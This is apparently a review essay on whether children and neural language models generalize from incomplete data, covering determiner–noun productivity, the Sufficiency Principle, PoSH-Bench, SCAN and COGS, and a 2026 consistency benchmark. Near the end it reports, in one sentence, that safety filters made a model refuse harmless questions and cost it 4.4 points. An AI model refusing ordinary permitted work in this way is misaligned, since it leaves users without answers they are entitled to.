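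Researchers disagree about when children begin to combine determiners and nouns productively. Yang finds a productive rule in the earliest speech that can be tested. Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024), in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, find a gradual change. They recorded 64 children with their parents for 90 minutes every four months, and counted a child as productive once the child had used at least two nouns with both "a" and "the". Children met this criterion at about 30 months on average, nine months after their first "a" or "the". *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category* points out that recordings of individual children are small, that most nouns in them are rare, and that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar data.

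The children in Alhama and colleagues' study produced pairs that their parents had not used in the recordings, but the children could have heard those pairs at other times. Alhama and colleagues therefore trained a small Transformer only on the recorded speech of all the parents, so that they knew everything in its training data. When it had to supply the missing word in the children's sentences, it also produced pairs that were absent from that data, and it became productive at about the same point as the children (a correlation of 0.71). Parents' speech is thus enough for a learner with no built-in grammatical categories to produce pairs it has not encountered. This makes it more likely that the children were doing the same, though it can't prove that any particular phrase was new to a child.

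### A limit on how much can be missing

Charles Yang has also proposed a limit on the gaps a child will fill, which he calls the Sufficiency Principle. If a rule could apply to *N* words and the child has heard *M* of them follow it, the child extends the rule to the other *N* − *M* words only if *N* − *M* is at most *N* divided by the natural logarithm of *N*. The fraction of words for which the child can do without evidence shrinks as *N* grows, from about 4 out of 10 to 22 out of 100 and 145 out of 1,000.

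The most common nouns satisfy the principle, although Adam's nouns as a whole do not, since about two thirds of them appear with only one of "a" and "the". By the formula above, about 8 of the 100 most common nouns in such a sample would lack one of the two words, well below the limit of 22. Among the 200 most common, about 50 would lack one, above the limit of 38. A child could therefore learn early that "a" and "the" combine freely with nouns, from a small vocabulary of common nouns, nearly all of which it has heard with both words, and then apply the rule to rare nouns.

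The principle puts a number on "a significant fraction", which the argument from human learning does not. Lake and colleagues' adults saw two of the four color words on each side of "zup". The two missing words are within the limit of 2.9, so the principle correctly predicts that the adults would generalize. If Hadley and Hayward's restricted names divide evenly, four of the twelve never appear as subjects, which is within the limit of 4.8. But in Wold and colleagues' experiment with added verbs, the limit is 3.8 of the eight verbs, and the second half of a command lacks six at 1 bit of entropy and four at 2 bits. A learner who followed the principle would not generalize at 1 bit, where the standard networks did poorly, or at 2 bits, where the missing verbs narrowly exceed the limit but the Transformer scored about 80 percent.

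Yang developed the principle to explain how children learn rules with exceptions, so applying it to artificial commands is an extrapolation. If it holds there, a test that withholds a large enough fraction of the commands requires networks to generalize where people would not.

### A search for the missing sentences

Pullum and Scholz examine a stronger claim than the one for which Wold and colleagues cite Pinker. The stronger claim is that children come to know facts about their language for which the crucial evidence is too rare to reach them. Pullum and Scholz treat the incompleteness of children's data as one point among many in debates about innate knowledge. They examined four well-known examples of the stronger claim and found that none supported the claim.

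The most famous example is the kind of question Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier modelled, such as "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" Noam Chomsky maintained that a person might live much or all of their life without hearing a question that shows which "is" has to move to the front.

Pullum and Scholz found such questions in every collection they searched. The fifteenth question in the *Wall Street Journal* was one: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" A single recording of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina contained three, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

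Pullum and Scholz estimate that at least 1 percent of all questions are of this kind. Even a child who has heard only 10 million words by age three has heard about 2.5 million utterances, at four words each. About 30 percent of these, or 750,000, are questions, and 1 percent of those is 7,500. They add that the child would still have heard 750 if their estimate were ten times too high.

Pullum and Scholz describe their searches as pilot studies, and their estimate assumes that newspapers and speech to children contain such questions at similar rates. In a reply the same year, Julie Legate and Charles Yang put the figure for speech to children at less than 0.1 percent. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Legate and Yang counted a share of all sentences, while Pullum and Scholz's figure is 1 percent of questions, or 0.3 percent of all utterances. Xiulin Yang and colleagues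 found 0.22 percent in a mixture of speech and simple writing. In 2.5 million utterances, there would be fewer than 2,500 crucial questions at Legate and Yang's rate and 5,500 at 0.22 percent. Such questions are rare but do occur, so the dispute is over how many a learner needs.

Sentences such as "There is a car coming" offer a rough comparison. They show that English requires a subject even when the subject means nothing. According to Yang, they make up about 1 percent of speech to children, and children keep leaving out subjects until around their third birthday. If children learn more slowly from rarer evidence, they should master the questions later, and they do. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children aged about three to four and a half formed the questions correctly 38 percent of the time, while children from that age to almost six did so 80 percent of the time. This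 fits slow learning from rare examples, but the questions are also longer and harder to produce, which could explain the delay equally well.

Even plentiful examples of such questions would show a child only that the right form is grammatical, not that the wrong one is ungrammatical, a point Pullum and Scholz credit to Robert Freidin. This is the same problem as with "donate", and Pullum and Scholz deliberately leave it aside. Their search also concerns a rare sentence structure. The words in Nina's questions were all in ordinary positions, so the result doesn't show how many combinations of word and position a child never hears.

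### When a model's result applies to children

An experimenter can keep a type of sentence out of a network's training text to see whether the network learns it anyway, but nobody can keep one from a child for years. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) explains when the result would apply to people.

Suppose a network learns some part of grammar after experimenters remove the sentences that seemed necessary for learning it. If the network had no advantage over a child, a child could learn it without those sentences too. This holds even if the network had disadvantages, such as being unable to see what the sentences were about. But if the network fails, those disadvantages may be the reason, so the failure applies to children only if the network had every advantage that a child has.

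Children see and touch the things people talk about, take part in conversations and hear intonation. Language models usually have far more text, much of it edited and punctuated, and a more exact working memory. Experimenters can easily reduce the amount of text a model gets but can hardly give it a child's sensory and social experience, so Warstadt and Bowman expect to learn more from models' successes than from their failures. If a model succeeded without any advantage over children, that would prove that the data are sufficient for at least one learner with a bias of its own. A failure would not prove that every general learner must fail, or that children need inborn knowledge of grammar.

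A model's success also wouldn't prove that children learn as it does, since something learnable may still be inborn. Alhama and colleagues mention deaf children whose hearing parents have not exposed them to a sign language. These children invent gestures and combine determiners with nouns, although their parents' gestures contain no such combinations. Children may therefore have some inborn basis for this part of grammar, even though the Transformer learned it from speech alone.

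### Text with the evidence removed

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, amounts that match estimates of how much young children hear. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing. They made one version of the text without any sentences that gave direct evidence for any of four grammatical patterns, and another with such sentences restored at their natural rate. These sentences were rare in the original text, at about 0.22 percent for questions and 0.07 percent for reflexive pronouns.

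Their test, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 pairs of sentences. The model is right if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable, so guessing gives 50 percent. The pairs cover these patterns:

- *Questions* of the kind that Pullum and Scholz looked for.
- *Islands*, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
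- *Reflexives*. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "himself" would be wrong.
- *"Wanna"*. "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, because "who" is the one laughing.

The table compares Transformers with a simple model that records only sequences of up to five words.

| | Transformer, 10 million words, evidence removed | Transformer, 50 million, evidence removed | Transformer, 50 million, evidence restored | Five-word model, 50 million, evidence removed |
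|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the Transformers beat chance on all four patterns with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. This result is weak for questions because the five-word model did slightly better. A score a few points above chance therefore need not reflect any grasp of sentence structure. Restoring the crucial questions made almost no difference, and with 100 million words the Transformers scored 51.9 percent. The results for islands and reflexives are stronger evidence that other sentences can make up for the missing ones, because the Transformers scored well above the five-word model on these patterns at 50 million words.

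Children learn faster than the Transformers. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5 percent at about age four to 89.4 percent at six, whereas the Transformers reached only 73.1 percent after training on 100 million words. Children's accuracy on one kind of island rose from 55.3 to 92.5 percent within about a year. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the children acted out sentences or produced their own instead of choosing between two.

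Under Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, the low scores for questions don't count against general learning, because the models had only text. The successes are more informative, but the comparison with children isn't perfectly fair because the text included punctuation and a million or more words of *TinyStories*, a collection written by an AI system that had learned from far more language than any child hears.

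Yang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding biases. They trained some models on strings of nested brackets, guided others with diagrams of sentence structure, and made others focus on nearby words early in training. The diagrams helped with questions and reflexives, and combining brackets with the focus on nearby words helped with islands. None of the biases helped with all four patterns, but the diagrams and the focus on nearby words clearly improved scores on broader grammar tests.

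The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, has given researchers a common set of training data. In a stricter test by Chang and colleagues (2025), models trained on 10 to 100 million words of this data failed to learn two of the three kinds of island. Models also score higher on islands in PoSH-Bench than in three other benchmarks, so their success with islands depends partly on the choice of test sentences.

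Other researchers have removed constructions from ordinary text with similar results. Patil and colleagues (2024) found that models could still judge many grammatical patterns, including islands and reflexives, after training on text without direct examples of them. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models could learn about them from related, less rare phrases. All these experiments remove a structure but leave the words in their usual positions, so they resemble the "cake on the plate" gaps in COGS more than the "hedgehog" gaps. Because the rest of the text is natural, common words still appear in nearly all the grammatical positions they can fill.

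### New words in small corpora

Experiments that add an invented word to natural text are closer to Hadley's zoo story. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, with each sentence appearing up to 100 times. The models were then tested on, for example, whether an invented noun was singular or plural, or whether an invented verb could take an object.

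For some models, the training data included the correct test sentence, and their scores generally rose as it was repeated more often. For others, the data included a sentence with the same structure but different words. This helped with about half of the seven patterns but not with the rest, even after 100 repetitions. Sentences that showed the same fact through a different structure rarely helped.

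In one case, seeing more examples made the models worse. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" shows that the new verb "wug" takes an object, because "what" is its object. But the more often the models saw such sentences, the less they accepted "wug" with an object after it. Oba and colleagues suspect that the models had learned only that "wug" comes at the end of a sentence. This resembles the result of barring a frequent word from a position, since the new verb had appeared many times and always in the same place.

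Oba and colleagues consider the models' failures unlike human learning, but they did not test any people. Their new words were arbitrary symbols without endings, which made them harder than any words a child meets. When they instead used made-up words that looked like English and took a plural "-s", accuracy on three patterns was between 81 and 91 percent before the models had seen the words, compared with between 47 and 62 percent for the bare symbols. Children hear words with endings, so the failures with bare symbols don't apply to them.

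*Generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) compared models with children on the dative alternation. Misra and Kim trained ten small Transformers on 4.2 million words of speech to American children, about 12 percent of what a three-year-old may have heard. They then taught each model a new verb by training it repeatedly on a single sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to me", and updating only its representation of the verb. They measured the probability each model assigned to sentences with the verb in the other dative pattern.

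The models extended a new verb more readily from "pilked me the ball" to "pilked the ball to me" than the other way round. Conwell and Demuth's three-year-olds had shown the same preference. Misra and Kim suggest that this may be because the models also assigned the pattern with "to" a higher probability for familiar verbs, and that children may expect it more too. The match is therefore weak evidence that models and children generalize in the same way. The measure also has no threshold for acceptance, so it shows which extension a model prefers but not whether the model would accept either.

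Before teaching new verbs, Misra and Kim examined gaps that arose naturally in the training text. They found 26 English verbs that occurred in only one of the two dative patterns. Twelve, such as "deliver" and "owe", allow both patterns in adult English, so their gaps were accidents of the sample. The other fourteen, such as "say" and "explain", allow only one. A learner who looked only at which patterns were missing could not tell the two groups apart.

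The models could tell the two groups of verbs apart to some extent. They gave the missing pattern a higher probability for verbs that allow it, and how often the verb occurred did not explain the difference. Misra and Kim conclude that the other words around a verb must contain clues. The effect was modest. For verbs that had occurred only with "to", it was a factor of about 1.3 in probability per token (a word or part of a word), and the models still gave the familiar pattern a higher probability for both groups. But they ranked the missing patterns that a learner should accept above those it should reject, after training on about an eighth of a three-year-old's input.

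## Whether human learning can set a standard for machines

Both children and networks trained on a child-sized amount of text can extend some words to positions where they have never encountered them. According to the argument from human learning, a test of a machine must withhold a significant fraction of the allowed combinations from training, because people learn from incomplete data. Whether that follows depends on what the tester wants to find out.

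In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on how language systems generalize, partly by the researchers' motives. They argue that the motive determines which kind of generalization is desirable and what can be concluded from a success or failure. Some researchers want models that generalize as people do, or use models to learn about people. Others want to know where they can use a system, or whether it has learned the intended task. Hupkes and colleagues put research on learning from less data in the same category as research on fairness, because systems that need less data can serve languages with little text.

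Researchers could use a test with many missing combinations to model human cognition, to measure how much a system learns from little data, or to judge whether people can rely on the system. Pinker's claim that people learn from incomplete data supports some of these uses much more strongly than others.

### Modelling human cognition

Anyone who offers a network as a model of human learning has to accept a comparison with people. The comparison justifies the incompleteness requirement only if people fill large gaps in their data and the network faces similar gaps with similar resources. Pinker claims that people learn from incomplete data, but he does not specify how large the gaps are. A good model of a person would also have to leave some gaps unfilled, as people do with verbs.

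A test closer to the human situation would reproduce the gaps in what children hear, which mostly involve rare words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that models trained on realistic amounts of text under controlled conditions can help test theories of how people learn language, although the evidence so far is tentative. One well-chosen gap can be enough for such an experiment, so researchers don't need to withhold a large fraction of the possible combinations.

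A common objection is that people have advantages that the tested networks lack. A child who hears "otter" can see the animal, knows that animals chase each other, and may have inborn expectations about grammar, while a network trained on strings of symbols has only the strings. Experimenters can reduce the difference by giving people meaningless materials, as Halford and colleagues did, or by giving a network prior practice, as Lake and Baroni did. But as Warstadt and Bowman argued, when a network lacks advantages that people have, its successes are informative and its failures are much less so. Human learning is of little use as a standard if nobody can interpret a network's failure to meet it.

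*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) suggests studying networks in the spirit of comparative psychology, as researchers study the communication of other primates. Modern networks have strong built-in biases, such as gates that control how much of an earlier state to keep, but these differ from the biases that linguists attribute to people. On this view, a network that generalizes differently from people is still interesting as evidence of another way to handle language.

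### Learning from little data

A researcher can find out which of two systems learns more from little data by training both on the same data and comparing their scores, without knowing anything about people. Human learning shows that a better result is possible. To use it as a target, the researcher would need figures for how much people have heard, how much was missing and how well they did. Pinker's claim includes no such figures, and estimates of how much a child has heard by age five differ by up to a factor of ten.

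Missing combinations are also a poor measure of how much data a system needs in general. In one of Wold and colleagues' experiments, halving the number of training commands hardly affected the Transformer, but keeping verbs out of a position did affect it. It is also unclear when to start counting a learner's examples. Lake and Baroni's network learned a new language from fourteen examples, but only after practising on 100,000 others. For a child, the count starts at birth, but evolution may already have supplied some of the structure that a network has to learn from its data.

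An engineer may not care how people learn grammar if a machine can reach the same competence from more data. Baroni describes a network that came close to people at choosing the right verb form. Gulordava and colleagues trained it on a large body of Wikipedia text, then gave it pairs of nonsense sentences that differed only in a verb form. For example, they paired "I realize the wars on which I should revise your hunt understand" with the same sentence ending incorrectly in "understands". Using nonsense kept the network from relying on familiar phrases. In Italian, it chose the right form 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for people.

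The best reply to the engineer is that more data do not remove all the gaps. A new word has few recorded uses, and some languages have little text. Larger samples also bring in more rare words, so the share of empty cells need not fall, as the comparison of the Brown Corpus with Adam's speech showed. This is a good reason to test machines on new and rare words, but a weaker reason to withhold combinations of common words, because a larger sample contains most of those.

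Even someone who accepts human learning as the target has to decide what fraction of combinations to withhold, since "a significant fraction" is not a specific amount. The human evidence doesn't settle the amount either. Adults in Lake and colleagues' study coped well with half the combinations for "zup" missing, whereas Yang's Sufficiency Principle limits the fraction that can be missing, and this limit shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The study and the principle concern different learners and different grids, and Yang's limit is a theoretical prediction.

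Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the fraction of combinations withheld and reporting the score at each level, much as Wold and colleagues did with entropy. They can test people at the same levels if they need a human score. This is a sound way to compare systems, but it means no longer treating the incompleteness requirement as a condition of a valid test. A test that withheld 5 percent of the combinations would simply be easier than one that withheld 50 percent in the same language.

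### Relying on a system

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system wants to know how often it will fail in use. A test can help if its new combinations resemble those the system will encounter. Pinker's claim about how children learn is not relevant to this. The right fraction of combinations to withhold from training depends on the use. A system that translates routine weather reports will encounter few new combinations, while one that follows spoken instructions in a home will encounter many.

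Human performance does not set the right level for machines either. Hupkes and colleagues point out that programs that identify a text's language already generalize better than people, and would hardly be useful if they did not.

Withholding combinations is still valuable for this purpose because networks can fail on them after passing a random test. Baroni reports that recurrent networks carried out 100 percent of the test commands in SCAN correctly when the experimenters had withheld a random fifth of all commands. When "jump" had appeared only by itself in training, recurrent networks correctly carried out 12.5 percent of the longer commands containing it. A user who knew only the score on random commands would have trusted the networks too much.

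### The learner's bias and the designer's guess

A learner never fills a gap because of the data alone. In the example of sixteen combinations, a hundred sentences favoured excluding the missing combination by 635 to 1, so a learner that includes it must have a bias toward the full pattern. A designer who guesses that the experimenter prefers full patterns can build in that bias, and the test then partly measures whether the designer guessed correctly. In Wold and colleagues' experiments, only one model succeeded at every level of entropy, and it did so because its designers had specified by hand which verbs were interchangeable.

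Baroni grants that if "jump" appears only by itself in training, a network could reasonably treat it as different from other verbs and not use it in longer commands. In support, Baroni cites experiments by Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus, in which adults learning miniature languages often used verbs only in the one pattern where they had heard them.

An experimenter can meet this objection by withholding combinations that a learner could reasonably infer from the rest of the data. Loula and colleagues withheld only the SCAN commands that combine "around" with "right". Their training data included many examples of "around left", and "left" and "right" worked the same way in all other commands. Recurrent networks still interpreted only 2.5 percent of the withheld commands correctly, so reasonable caution about an unusual word does not explain their failure.

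A convolutional network did better, scoring 56.7 percent on these commands and 69.2 percent on the commands with "jump", but its errors followed no rule. It could carry out "run around right" but not "walk around right". A learner would have succeeded on both if it had the correct rule, and failed on both if it had taken "around right" to be impossible. The pattern of errors therefore shows more about the network's bias than the average score does.

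In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts also look beyond the average, comparing a COGS task that models generally solve with one on which no model of the time made any progress. They argue that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks. If so, a low score on the hard task reflects the task as well as the model.

A designer could still tailor a network to one test. Researchers can make this harder by training the same network on several languages with different regularities, including some in which it should leave gaps empty. The objection is weak when the goal is to model human cognition, because researchers then want to know whether the network's bias matches people's.

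### How systematic language is

The standard also assumes that speakers can recombine words freely, so that a learner who knows the parts ought to know the rest. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies that natural languages work this way. Johnson adapts a definition by Robert Cummins, under which a language is systematic if speakers can replace any word with another of the same grammatical category and still have a grammatical sentence. English breaks this rule in every category that Johnson examines, as these examples illustrate:

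| Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|
| John stowed his gear | John put his gear |
| I threw water onto the flowers | I drenched water onto the flowers |
| Alice showed Martha the book | Alice described Martha the book |
| The men each read the book | The men every read the book |
| The basket is full | John is fond |

Johnson draws on Pinker's 1989 book and on experiments by Gropen and colleagues for some of the verbs. Wold and colleagues cite the same book for the incompleteness requirement, but it also provides evidence that many gaps in English should stay empty.

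One could defend systematicity by dividing the categories more finely, so that "put" and "stow" belong to different ones. Johnson replies that this makes the claim true by definition, because words that behave differently would never share a category. It also conflicts with how linguists explain the facts. "Boil" allows "The meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled" in the sense that she boiled something. "Eat" allows "Mary ate" but not "The meat ate" in the sense that somebody ate it. "Cook" allows both patterns. Placing "cook" in two overlapping classes explains why it shares some behaviour with each of the other verbs, which three separate classes would leave unexplained.

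Johnson's argument implies that a network can fail a test on unseen combinations and still be systematic. Suppose a network accepts "John loves Sue" and "Sue shot John" but rejects "Sue loves John". It has not learned English, but Johnson points out that it may have learned a perfectly systematic language with different categories. Similarly, a network that never uses "hedgehog" as an object may have classed it as a noun that can only be a subject. An experimenter can say that the network learned the wrong classes, but needs an independent reason to say that it lacks systematicity.

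Baroni, too, notes that parts of language follow fuzzier laws. For instance, speakers extend irregular verb forms to similar-sounding words, and the meaning of a derived word is often only partly predictable from its parts. Because networks generalize by similarity, Baroni hopes they will help explain such cases.

Defenders of the tests can reply that some parts of language are close to systematic even if the whole is not. Ordinary English nouns can be either subject or object with few exceptions, so "hedgehog" is a fair choice. Johnson allows for a restricted version of systematicity if somebody can justify the choice of categories, but doesn't see how to do so. Justifying them may be difficult for a general theory of language, but a tester only needs categories in which the right answer is known.

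Johnson knows of no truly systematic systems of any complexity except the languages of logic and mathematics, which people designed to be systematic. SCAN, an artificial command language, is also designed to be systematic. It may be reasonable to require a high score on SCAN from a system that has to handle formal notation, but the way children learn English is weak support for that requirement.

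### Correct behaviour and generalization

All of these tests use a training set that the experimenters know, but people usually judge AI systems by their answers alone. Researchers largely agree on a definition of compositional behaviour that Wold and colleagues quote from a 2024 survey by McCurdy and colleagues. Under this definition, if a model correctly handles the parts that people see in an input, alone or in other combinations, it must also handle the whole input correctly.

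The definition doesn't mention training data. Suppose two models both interpret "The otter chased the girl" correctly, but one was trained on thousands of sentences with "otter" as a subject and the other on none. Both behave as the definition requires, but only the second has shown strong systematicity. An ordinary test can establish correct behaviour, but to establish generalization, researchers also need to know what the model generalized from, as Wold and colleagues point out.

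McCurdy and colleagues' definition is also weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, which Goodale and Mascarenhas describe as a two-way dependence between sentences, where a person understands one if and only if they understand the other. The definition requires only that a model that gets the parts right also gets the whole right. A model that got all the parts wrong would satisfy it trivially, so a high degree of compositional behaviour is impressive only in a model that gets many parts right.

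A user who wants to rely on a system can accept correct behaviour regardless of how the system acquired it. Researchers who want to model human learning, or to measure how much a system learns from little data, also need to know what the system was trained on.

### Models with unknown training text

Testers can hardly apply the incompleteness requirement to the largest language models, because the training text is too vast for anyone to record every word in every position, and companies often keep it secret. Wold and colleagues call such detailed knowledge "generally intractable" for real-world text, which is why they used an artificial language.

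Pretrained models can get inflated scores if their pretraining text already contained the combinations that a test treats as unseen. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) examined T5, which may well have seen "hedgehog" as an object before it was trained on COGS. When Kim and colleagues replaced such words with character strings absent from its pretraining text, or with entirely new codes, T5 did worse than on the original test. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms this, reporting a drastic drop for pretrained models and none for models without pretraining.

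The strangeness of the replacements may explain part of the drop. Oba and colleagues' models also did worse with bare symbols than with made-up words that looked like English. The corrected scores may therefore understate how well these models generalize, although the original scores overstate it.

Another approach is to keep the training text fixed and adapt the test to it. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) describes a method that controls how far training and test data differ in their parts and in how those parts are combined. The method normally requires control over both sets of data, but researchers could in principle apply it to a fixed training text by compiling only the test sentences, provided they had access to that text.

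Researchers without access to a model's training data have to estimate which combinations it has seen. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied models that match pictures with descriptions. They first used artificial data, so they knew which pairings the models had seen, and found that accuracy was lower on new pairings than on familiar ones. For three existing benchmarks, they used COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, as a stand-in for the training data and measured how much each benchmark overlapped with it. Such an estimate can show that a benchmark rewards familiarity, but it can't show that any particular combination was missing from training.

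### Consistency across versions of a question

A tester who doesn't know what a model has read can still check whether it answers closely related questions consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exam has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill, with changed names, reordered clauses or a different picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get it wrong, although AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest.

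Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance of a correct answer on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four versions, which makes sixteen answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
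| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Much of the fall from left to right comes from the scoring rule, under which one error in sixteen answers fails a family. Some of it is unrelated to ability, such as the 4.4 points Claude Opus 5.5 lost because safety filters blocked answers to harmless questions.

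The distribution of errors within a family is more informative. A model that lacked the necessary skill should fail on most of the versions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 percent chance of answering a single question correctly all four times. If its failures on different versions were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4 percent, of the families. It actually passed 80.5 percent, so failure on one version was only a weak sign of failure on the others. For the twelve best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on just one version. The convolutional network that could "run around right" but not "walk around right" was similarly inconsistent.

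But different models often fail on the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 attempts, compared with 11 errors on the other three versions combined. Reviewers had judged that all four followed the same logic, but something evidently made this one harder. People might find it harder too, but Kelly and colleagues gave them only the original questions.

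Most of the errors also have little to do with recombining familiar parts. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to classify the wrong answers and a second to check the labels. About 73 percent of them came from misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting objects. In 8 percent, the model received an altered version of a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle with one condition changed, and answered the original. These errors come closest to a failure of systematic generalization, because the model responds to a familiar arrangement of the parts when the question contains a new one.

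The scores probably understate how well models handle everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong at least once. They also dropped original questions that more than one person in four got wrong. People working without calculators or other aids answered the remaining original questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time.

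If a person with that accuracy made errors independently, they would get all four versions of a question right about 68 percent of the time, and give sixteen correct answers in a row about 21 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent, but people might well fall short of the consistency that the exam measures. Someone who plans to let a system work unsupervised can still reasonably demand that consistency, because the demand depends on how much harm errors would do, not on how people learn.
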